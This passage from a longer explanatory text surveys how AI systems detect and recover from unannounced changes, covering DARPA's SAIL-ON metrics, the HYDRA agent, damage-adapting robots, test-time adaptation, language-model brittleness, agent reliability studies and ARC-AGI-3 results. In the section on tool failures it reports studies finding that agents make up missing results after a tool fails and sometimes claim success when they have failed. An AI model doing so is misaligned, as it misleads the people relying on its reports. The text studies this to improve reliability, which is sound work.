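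Broad training is more promising as protection against accidents than against attacks. If a weak spot affects one input in a million, most users will never encounter it, but an attacker can search for it and then use it every time. The Go program KataGo played millions of games against itself without learning to protect its rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, continuing to update the program while its opponents are learning to beat it.

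## Can learning agents recover from changes they were not told about?

A program that keeps learning while in use has to cope with unannounced changes. From 2019 to 2023, DARPA funded research on this problem through its SAIL-ON programme. When it announced the programme, DARPA (2019) contrasted AI's mastery of chess and Go with its difficulty in adapting to changing weather, unfamiliar terrain and an adversary's surprise actions. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), lists brittleness among the reasons why expert systems failed.

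### Secret changes

DARPA defined novelty as a situation that violates an assumption about the world, whether or not anyone has stated it. For example, the designers of a chess program may never have written down that a captured piece stays off the board. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) lists the DARPA programme's eight types of novelty, with a chess example of each. In one example, captured pieces return to the game after a delay, and in another, every piece moves forward one square every three turns.

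In earlier research, the people who built an agent often also chose the changes used to test it, as Anderson and colleagues did with their grid. DARPA separated the two jobs. Ten teams built agents, and six others wrote software that generated changes in Angry Birds, Minecraft, Monopoly and other settings, with a firewall between the two groups. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types of change in three settings and a military simulation.

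Each trial is a long series of games or similar tasks. At some point the evaluators introduce a change without telling the agent, and the change lasts until the end of the trial. The agent should detect the change, characterise it and adapt to it. These steps closely match noting, assessing and guiding in the metacognitive loop. However, DARPA focused on an agent's assumptions about the outside world, and a perturbation can also be a change in the system itself.

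### Measuring detection and recovery

A conventional agent, the baseline, plays the same series for comparison. The main measures are as follows.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Correct detection | share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it happens and not before |
| Delay | number of games before the agent detects the change, averaged over correctly detected trials |
| False alarms | share of trials in which the agent reports a change before there is one |
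| Reaction performance | agent's performance after the change ÷ baseline's performance before it |
| Task improvement | agent's performance after the change ÷ (agent's + baseline's performance after it) |

Suppose the baseline wins 80 per cent of its games before a change and 30 per cent afterwards. The agent wins 40 per cent of its first ten games after the change and 72 per cent of all hundred games after it. Its reaction performance is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 at first and 0.72/0.80 = 0.9 overall. Its overall task improvement is 72/(72 + 30), or 0.71. A score of 0.5 would mean it did no better than the baseline.

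The detection measures penalise false alarms heavily. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each game and the change comes after 30 games, false alarms will spoil about 26 per cent of its trials before the change. The delay measure is more lenient because it excludes trials in which the agent missed the change, so an agent that detects only the most obvious changes can look fast.

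Reaction performance is an imperfect measure of perturbation tolerance because it compares the agent with the baseline's past performance instead of the agent's own. An agent that falls from 95 to 80 per cent and stays there would score a perfect 1 in this example without recovering. An agent can also score well because the change hardly affects it, which Holder and colleagues say happened in some cases.

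The unit used to measure delay also matters. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical-reasoning tests, measures delay in whole tasks, so the shortest possible delay is one task. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) measures it in single time steps, which is more informative for a robot that could fall over within one task. The programme's military simulation, described in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), gives half marks to an agent that detects a change and aborts its mission.

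Agents could do well without detecting many of the changes. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports independent tests of one agent on Monopoly, where it won 76 per cent of its games when nothing had changed. It won 82 per cent of its games under one group of changes, despite a detection rate of only 32 per cent, but just 29 per cent under another group, where its detection rate was 48 per cent. Across all nine groups, the correlation between detection rate and win rate was only 0.17.

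Nine groups are too few to settle the matter, but Holder and colleagues also concluded from the programme as a whole that performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some changes leave a good strategy intact or even make a game easier, so an agent can miss them without performing worse. More surprisingly, Holder and colleagues found that characterising a change did not significantly help agents adapt to it.

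### HYDRA, an agent that repairs its model

One of the programme's agents, HYDRA, works much like a metacognitive loop. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe how it makes plans from an explicit model of how objects move and what each action does. HYDRA simulates each plan to predict the states it should pass through, carries the plan out, and calculates an inconsistency score:

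*C* = (1/*n*) × Σ γⁱ × ‖observed state *i* − predicted state *i*‖

Here *n* is the number of states, and the bars stand for the distance between two states. The factor γ is below 1, so later states count for less. Otherwise, small errors that build up during a run would dominate the score. If *C* reaches a threshold, HYDRA looks for a change to its model that would have predicted what it observed.

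In the main test, HYDRA pushes a cart in four directions to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. Its model contains 14 numbers, such as the strength of gravity and the mass of the cart, that it can adjust in fixed increments. It simulates the same plan with different adjustments, favouring those that give a low *C* and need few increments. It stops when *C* falls below 0.009.

After seven episodes, the team made the cart ten times as heavy. In one repair, HYDRA added 9 to the assumed mass of 1, which gave the correct mass and a *C* of about 0.007. If a repair of up to nine steps can change only one of the 14 numbers, up or down, there are 14 × 2 × 9 = 252 possible repairs. If it can combine changes to several numbers, there are about 50 million. The search doesn't have to try them all, but it still took 19 seconds on a laptop, compared with 1.34 seconds when each repair could change only one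 number.

Mohan and colleagues compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair and with a deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table.

| Agent | Performance just after the change | Later performance |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | about 40% | about 100%, in as few as 6 episodes |
| Planner without repair | about 40% | remained poor |
| Deep Q-network, still learning | about 20% | about 40% after 300 episodes |
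| Deep Q-network, no longer learning | about 20% | remained poor |

When the team made each push two or four times as strong, performance fell by 80 to 90 per cent and then recovered within a few episodes. With the fourfold change, HYDRA's first repair was sometimes wrong, but HYDRA corrected it after seeing more episodes. Roughly doubling gravity required no repair. At about eight times normal gravity the cart was uncontrollable, and HYDRA kept trying repairs that could not help. To stop, it would have needed a way to recognise that the task was hopeless, such as the metacognitive loop's rule about time passing without progress.

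Recovery was slower in Angry Birds, where the agent's model was less accurate. After an increase in gravity, HYDRA took about 20 episodes to return to its earlier performance, with wide variation among the five trials.

HYDRA can also take advantage of changes that make a task easier. In a Minecraft task, the team made each tree produce more wood. HYDRA updated its model after one episode and then needed fewer actions, which raised its average score from about 10,000 to 15,000. A monitor that checked only for a fall in performance would have missed the change. HYDRA detected it because its model also predicts how much wood each tree will produce, but it had to cut a tree first.

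The comparison with the unrepaired planner is good evidence that repair caused the recovery. The comparison with the deep Q-network is less fair, because HYDRA started with a nearly correct model of the physics and only had to find one wrong number, which its designers had already made adjustable. HYDRA can change the strength of gravity in its model but cannot add a force the model lacks. Mohan and colleagues also chose changes for these experiments that they expected HYDRA to handle, so the results lack the protection of SAIL-ON's firewall.

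One of HYDRA's responses needs no diagnosis. In some altered Angry Birds levels, if HYDRA hit the lower of two targets first, blocks fell and shielded the other. HYDRA responded by moving the target at the top of its list to the end. It kept losing without this rule but went on to win about half its games with it.

### Robots that recover from damage

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out the structure of its body by experiment. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models of itself that fitted the result. It then looked for a movement for which the models predicted different results, so that trying it would rule some of them out. After 16 movements, it used the best model to design a gait. When the researchers removed part of one leg, the robot revised its model and designed a new gait.

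*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), by Antoine Cully and colleagues, describes a six-legged robot that adapts to damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot is used, a computer simulates many gaits and stores thousands of good ones in a map, with a predicted speed for each. The gaits are chosen to use the legs in different ways. After damage, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed. If the result is disappointing, it lowers its predictions for that gait and similar ones, then tries the most promising remaining gait.

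Suppose the best stored gait is predicted to reach 30 centimetres per second but reaches only 5 because it relies on a broken leg. The robot lowers its predictions for other gaits that use the legs in a similar way, and soon tries one that hardly uses the broken leg. It can recover in under two minutes without identifying what broke. The designers do not have to list possible kinds of damage, but the map must contain a gait that still works. The robot also needs a signal to start searching.

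Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) also removed the separate search in *LocoFormer*. They trained one neural network in simulation to control randomly generated two- and four-legged robots, some with wheels, whose masses, joints and motors varied widely. This is a broad form of domain randomization. During training, the network kept its memory when a robot fell and tried again, and the reward covered all the attempts. The network therefore received more reward if it used an early fall to improve later attempts.

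In use, the network's settings stay fixed, and it adapts only through its memory of recent movements, which covers at most 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. When the team locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it walked on the other three legs, although the training had not included locked knees. When they locked the wheels of another robot, it changed from rolling to walking.

Liu and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how far ten simulated robots not used in training could travel towards a goal.

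| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate network trained for each robot | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer without practice | 0.96 |
| Network told the robot's structure, with about 1.3 seconds of memory | 0.78 |
| Network with an older type of memory, trained in the same way as LocoFormer | 0.37 |

The last row shows that the network needed both varied training and a memory that could use what had just happened. The row above it suggests that several seconds of experience can help more than an accurate description of the robot's body.

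| Robot | Response to damage | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's | revises a model of its body, then designs a gait | part of a leg removed | 16 test movements, plus computing time |
| Cully and colleagues' | tries gaits from a stored map | broken or missing legs | under two minutes |
| LocoFormer's | adjusts its movements from recent experience | locked knee or wheels | seconds |

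The robots and tests differ too much for a strict ranking, but the later designs recover faster largely because they do more of the work in advance. They depend on a simulator accurate enough for gaits or habits learned there to work on a real robot. LocoFormer's adaptation also lasts only as long as its memory. If a joint stuck briefly once a minute, the network would have to adapt again each time. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's robot could keep its revised model as long as it stayed accurate.

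### Learning without labels

A walking robot gets quick feedback on its movements, because it either moves forward or falls. A deployed image classifier usually gets none, since nobody gives it the right answers. In test-time adaptation, a model still updates itself, using the unlabelled data it receives after deployment.

One well-known method, Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts a small part of a network to make its answers more confident. More exactly, it reduces the entropy

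*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*,

where *pₖ* is the probability that the model gives to class *k*. With two classes, a 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.67 and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33. The idea is that a model's confident answers are more often correct, so an adjustment that makes it confident about blurred pictures may also help it recognise them. But entropy is zero for any model that is completely certain, including one that calls every picture a cat. Repeated updates can push a model towards such a useless solution, which researchers call collapse.

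An invented example with a simpler method shows how this can happen. A machine takes one reading from each part on a production line. Good parts have readings around 0 and faulty parts around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the machine rejects any part with a reading above 2. After each large batch, it averages the readings of accepted and rejected parts separately, then moves its threshold to the midpoint between them. When good and faulty parts are equally common, this lets the machine adjust to slow sensor drift. But suppose every part is good for a while.

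| Batch | Threshold | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.16 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 33% |

The machine treats its own mistakes as examples of faulty parts, so each update leads to more mistakes. The threshold moves towards 0, where the machine would reject half of all good parts. Neither the sensor nor the parts have got worse, and a machine that never adapted would still reject only 2 per cent.

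Designers can reduce the danger by ignoring inputs that produce uncertain predictions, or by keeping the model's settings close to their original values. In 2023 Ori Press and colleagues tested several methods on long sequences of gradually changing image distortions. Almost all eventually did worse than a model that never adapted, while resetting the model at regular intervals worked at least as well as the best of them. Like Voyager 2's scheduled reset, this protects a system without having to detect a problem.

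A monitor could detect that rejections on the production line had jumped from 2 to 12 per cent, but a real run of faulty parts could cause the same jump, so someone would have to inspect a few of the rejected parts. Holder and colleagues similarly note that agents in perceptual tasks need outside feedback, such as labels for new images, while agents that act can look for information themselves.

### Is a separate detector necessary?

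LocoFormer shows that a system can recover from some unannounced changes without a separate anomaly detector, though it does seem to learn something like assessment. When Liu and colleagues ran the network on four humanoid robots without specifying which body it was controlling, its internal activity was similar at first but formed a distinct pattern for each body within five seconds.

Tests on language-model agents allow a closer comparison between explicit steps and learned adaptation. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took computing tasks that an agent could already solve and changed something its solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. They did not tell the agent about the change, but the goal stayed the same and the task remained solvable. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84 to 53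 per cent.

Adapting to the change was often harder than detecting it. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised the change in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78 per cent of attempts and Grok 4.20 in only 47 per cent. The weaker models tended to repeat an approach that had already failed. When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, the models regained an average of 72 per cent of their lost performance. This suggests that an accurate description of a change can be very useful, even though the SAIL-ON agents gained little from their own attempts to describe changes.

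Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in three ways.

| Training | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary tasks and changed versions of them | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same mixture, with the model labelling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

The labels were "execute", "inspect", "diagnose", "revise" and "verify", which are close to the steps of a metacognitive loop. Varied training made the larger difference, but the explicit steps added another eight percentage points. Rewarding the model for particular patterns of labels helped very little, and one such reward lowered its success on changed tasks to 25 per cent. Having the model reason about its own actions seems to matter, but forcing it through a fixed sequence can do harm.

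This is evidence for combining the two approaches, although even the best version failed at most of the changed tasks. The same software generated the changes for both training and testing, so the experiment is weaker evidence about changes of a completely new kind. On a harder set of tasks, training on changed versions raised success only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent.

Explicit detection is most useful when the response has serious consequences. A controller loses little by constantly adjusting its movements, but a system should not erase what it has learned or abandon a mission without good evidence that something has changed. Operators may also need to know about a fault that the system can work around. If a robot walks well on three legs, they might not notice a damaged knee, and a similar problem arose with the X-15's adaptive controls. HYDRA's repairs are easier to check because an engineer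 can see that the agent's model now uses a cart mass of 10 and then weigh the cart.

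## How brittle are today's language models and agents?

Engineers can't look up a value such as the mass of a cart inside a language model, so researchers usually study its brittleness by changing part of a question or task and comparing the results. By December 2026, the best models could work out how to play games whose rules nobody had explained, although their predecessors had failed almost completely only months before. But models from earlier that year still had trouble with reworded requests, and often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on the next.

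### Small changes to a question

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a widely used test, turned them into templates, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences to the problems. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The small kiwis still count, so he has 190, but some models subtracted five. Such sentences lowered the accuracy of o1-preview, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, by 17.5 percentage points, and the worst-affected model's by about 65.

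The results for changed numbers are weaker evidence than those for irrelevant sentences. On a set of 100 problems, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard deviation of 3 points, so chance alone could explain a drop of two or three points, but not one of 17.5. The kiwi error may still have little to do with arithmetic. People who write word problems normally mention only facts that matter, so a model may have interpreted the added sentence to mean that the small kiwis should be left out.

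### Brittleness, memorised answers and faulty tests

A model may also score lower on altered questions because it memorised the original answers, or because the new questions are harder. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) helps to separate these causes by changing difficult competition problems in two ways. Simple perturbations leave the original solution method intact, while hard perturbations change only a few words but make that method unusable.

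An invented example shows what each version can reveal.

| Version | Question | Correct answer | Memorised answer | Answer by the original method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What is the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20? | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Simple perturbation | The same, with a perimeter of 28 | 49 | 25 | 49 |
| Hard perturbation | The same as the original, but the sides must be different whole numbers | 24 | 25 | 25 |

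The original method is to make the rectangle a square. If a model answers 25 to the second question, it has probably memorised the original answer. If it gets the second question right but answers 25 to the third, it has probably used a familiar method without checking that it still applies, which is closer to brittleness.

On the hard perturbations, OpenAI's o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. These drops overstate the models' brittleness because the hard versions also require more advanced skills. The wrong answers are more informative than the total scores because they can show whether a model was still using the method that worked on the original problem.

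*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes several related tests, including one with six levels of numerical change, and reports that many studies attribute models' success to complex pattern matching rather than real understanding. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), Kai Yan and colleagues changed a single phrase in the conditions of elementary school problems. This change could cut the performance of leading models of the time, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by 60 per cent, often because the models gave the solution to the familiar version.

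Faulty test items can distort results in either direction. If 5 of a test's 100 official answers are wrong, a flawless solver scores 95, while a model that has memorised the official answers scores 100. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Without those tasks, agents' accuracy rose significantly and their confidence matched their results better, because they no longer lost marks for correct answers.

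Newer models have overtaken the ones in these mathematics tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks. There was no existing proof to memorise, so language models can do more than recite. The result doesn't show how often the same model would fail on a reworded school problem, because a model can solve very hard problems and still be inconsistent.

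### Running the same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured how erratic agents are. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents worked on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over many steps. The team ran each task five times unchanged. They also tested five rewordings of each task, injected tool failures, and changed the format of the tools and their data.

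Their measure of consistency is

*C* = the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solves a task. *C* is highest when the agent either always solves a task or always fails it.

Suppose agent A solves the same 80 of 100 tasks in every run, while agent B solves each task in four runs out of five. Both average 80 per cent accuracy, but A's consistency is 1 and B's is only 0.36. Users can learn which tasks not to give A, but B may fail at any task, and its chance of solving a given task five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

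Consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models did not reliably improve on both tests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The random sampling that models use to choose words was turned off where the settings allowed it. Much of the variation therefore came from other sources, such as rounding differences on busy servers.

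Inconsistency also makes perturbation tests harder to interpret. If an agent already fails a task one time in five, a single failure after a rewording is weak evidence that the rewording caused it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore divide average accuracy after a change by average accuracy before it, and cap the result at 1. But this ratio can miss new failures. If an agent solves tasks 1 to 80 before a change and tasks 21 to 100 afterwards, it scores 1 even though it now fails twenty tasks it used to solve.

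By this measure, most models handled tool failures and changed interfaces almost perfectly. Rewording caused more trouble. For example, an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but fail on "end my plan". How much trouble it caused varied substantially by model, though the newest models generally did somewhat better.

Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems like a bigger problem than a reworded request. A possible explanation is that a failed tool call usually produces an anomaly: an error message appears where a result was expected, which gives the agent a reason to respond. An agent that misreads a request gets no such signal and may complete the wrong task.

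### When tools fail

Agents can overcome many tool failures by trying again. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.2. If that applies to each call, a task with ten calls has an 89 per cent chance of at least one fault. But if the faults are independent and the agent tries each call up to three times, the chance that all three attempts fail is 0.2³, or 0.008. All ten calls then succeed in 92 per cent of tasks.

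Other faults do not go away. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) sorts common faults by whether a retry can succeed.

| Fault | Typical cause | Can a retry succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | slow service | yes |
| Dropped connection | problem with the server that distributes traffic | yes |
| Temporary usage limit | too many requests | yes |
| Permanent usage limit | suspended account | no |
| Partial response | data cut off in transit | yes |
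| Changed data format | new version of the tool | no |
| Out-of-date data | old copy in storage | no |

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) tested agents mainly on permanent faults. A program they placed between the agents and their tools could make calls fail once, intermittently or permanently. The 1,350 trials covered two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, three ways of building an agent around each, and three fault conditions.

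Faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, so the agents kept 40 per cent of their normal performance. The larger model, with 120 billion parameters, did not keep a larger share than the smaller one. Iannillo and Owotogbe conclude that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance" for these two models. One family of models is too little evidence for a general rule, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

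This result is compatible with the near-perfect scores at Princeton, because the tests differ in which models they used and how long the faults lasted. An agent that only retries would do well against brief faults but badly against permanent ones, which require it to find another way to do the task or report that it cannot finish. Some of the low scores may reflect reasonable behaviour, since an agent can't complete a task whose only source of data is gone.

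A much worse response is to make up the missing result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes do this even when an error message shows that the tool failed. Silent failures are even harder to handle. If a tool returns only the first 40 of 100 orders without a warning, the agent may add them up correctly but report a total far too low.

An agent could catch this error by comparing the number of orders it received with the number in the database. The paper proposes a similar monitor, which bases its decisions on the tools' outputs instead of the agent's unaided reflection. Like the metacognitive loop, the monitor needs something to compare with the observation. If the database doesn't report how many orders it holds, the agent must look for other evidence, such as a list that stops halfway through a month.

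An agent may report success when it has failed, so researchers also have to check for silent failures. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) injects faults around an isolated copy of GitLab, a website for managing software projects, and measures recovery by checking the site's final state.

### Can models correct their own mistakes?

Early results on self-correction were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one review and to 89.0 per cent after two. GPT-4 could not tell which of its answers were wrong, but it could correct some of them. Its accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent when the researchers used the correct answers to choose which problems it should reconsider.

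A little algebra shows why reviewing answers is risky for an accurate model. Let *a* be its accuracy before the review, *r* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *s* the share of right answers it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*r* − *as*,

so a review helps only if *r*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). At an accuracy of 95.5 per cent, the model must be more than 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 60 per cent, 1.5 times is enough. Anderson and colleagues faced a similar problem on the grid, where false alarms could outweigh the benefit of detecting real changes.

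Training can improve this balance. Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) rewarded a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash for improving its answers to competition mathematics problems on a second attempt.

| Model | First attempt | Corrected on second attempt | Spoiled on second attempt | After second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| After the training | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

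The two middle columns are shares of all the problems. The training made corrections only slightly more common, and most of the benefit came from teaching the model not to change right answers. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model had learned to check and revise its reasoning when rewarded mainly for correct final answers. The 2023 finding was therefore true of models at the time, but not a permanent limit on language models.

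A model still needs evidence of an error to correct itself. It can reflect at length on a truncated list of orders without discovering that sixty are missing. *ReliabilityBench* compares a plain agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, with one that also writes reflections on its failures. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the reflecting agent was less robust under a combination of stresses.

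### Do agents know when they have failed?

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They judged the answers mainly on calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures.

An agent can be well calibrated but bad at distinguishing its successes from its failures, or the reverse. Suppose it solves 80 of 100 tasks. If it reports 80 per cent confidence on every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find the 20 failures. If it reports 95 per cent for every success and 60 per cent for every failure, its confidence in the failures is far too high, but a user who checked every task below 80 per cent would catch all 20.

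Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. Discrimination matters more for recovery, because an agent has to identify which task to go back to.

An agent should also notice when an instruction leaves out information it needs. Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang tested this in *QuestBench* (2025) with problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact. Leading models usually chose the right question to ask in simple mathematics problems, but did so only 40 to 50 per cent of the time in logic and planning problems.

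Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents bug reports with important details removed. The agents had difficulty telling incomplete reports from complete ones, so they often did not ask for the missing details. When they did ask a simulated user, their performance rose by up to 74 per cent compared with working alone. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so the exact figures are out of date.

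Recognising a problem does not guarantee that an agent will change its approach either, as Singh and colleagues found with their altered computing tasks. Games without instructions test the whole sequence, from recognising a problem to changing approach, because a player's first theory of the rules is often wrong.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 such games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves and apply what it learns on one level to the next.

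About 500 members of the public played the games first. The median number of actions among people who completed a level became the human baseline for that level. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline, so a player who wins but takes many more actions can still get a low score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

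ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by two models that scored under 1 per cent. Both often identified an action's effect but not its purpose. In one game, Opus 4.7 quickly learned that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions testing the wrong rules.

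Success could also be misleading. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The level could be won despite this error. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets and never recovered. A monitor that checked only for failure would have flagged nothing in the first level, where the error began.

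OpenAI traced part of the difficulty to the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. After each action, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with this harness. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3 per cent and produced about a sixth as much text.

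Scores on the private games then rose quickly. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with results from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) and *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues). A provider adapter is a harness that uses the memory features the model's maker designed.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | no score given |
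| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | no score given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no score given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no score given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score given |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists that model's score as the record on 24 July. By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the maximum score using an adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness.

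ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, so it did not win by trying everything. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and what it planned to do next.

The gap between the columns shows that brittleness can be a property of the whole system, not just the model. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed. It scored 62.7 per cent at the highest setting, 17.5 per cent at the low setting and, oddly, 35.2 per cent with reasoning turned off. With the adapter, which gave it better memory, the reasoning setting mattered far less, and the model scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting.

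People playing the games can remember their earlier thoughts, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with human players fairer. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models with one another because it tests every model under the same conditions. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts different settings as long as testers state them and the cost.

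### Has broad training supplied the coping strategies?

Anderson and Perlis wanted designers to build in a few general strategies for dealing with trouble. The recent results may mean that broad training has supplied such strategies. Agents built on language models retry failed calls, inspect files, test their own work and look for another approach, although nobody gave them a table linking each anomaly to a repair.

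Some developers added an explicit cycle of checking. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test its predictions against everything that had happened so far, and revise it when they were wrong. This closely resembles the way HYDRA repairs its model, except that the language model could write rules its designers had never thought of. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4 per cent on the public games with this method, compared with 13.3 per cent on the standard harness. However, the method also gave the model a second attempt, with more reasoning, at any game on which it scored below 80, and kept the better result, so checking does not account for the whole difference.

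Others found similar methods useful. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Tycho, which can build and test a working model of each game and scored 100 per cent on the public games. Another entry, Retrodict, must show that a proposed rule explains the recorded history before it makes any more moves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test theories with short bursts of actions and record which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. This system ran an open-weight model on a single graphics processor with no internet access and scored 75.6 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so it does not show how much keeping these records helped.

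GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score with the adapter did not depend on any of these added procedures. When ARC Prize separately gave the model a place to run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, these included a program that compared its predictions with what it then observed. The model had in effect built a monitor with explicit expectations, which is good evidence that training can produce general methods of recovery as well as particular answers.

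But the games present easier conditions than most workplaces. Their rules are fixed, the player always sees accurate information, and a wrong move usually wastes only a few actions. An agent in an office may receive outdated data from a tool that appears to work, or an instruction with two plausible meanings, and it may not be able to undo a mistaken refund. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

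The Princeton results support the other reading, that failures remain hard to predict. Across 24 months of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. However, the newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Models that have since mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games may also be more reliable. Running the Princeton tests on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would show whether models become more consistent as they get better at learning unfamiliar rules.

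The two readings are compatible, because an agent can have a good strategy and use it only some of the time. An engineer could read the metacognitive loop's list of responses and see which repairs were available for a missed appointment. With a language model, the engineer has to run the agent and count how often it recovers. If it recovers from a fault in all five test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in a hundred attempts would take 299 runs without a failure. The engineer would need to test again after changing the model, the harness or the tools.

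## When should a system stop or ask instead of recovering?

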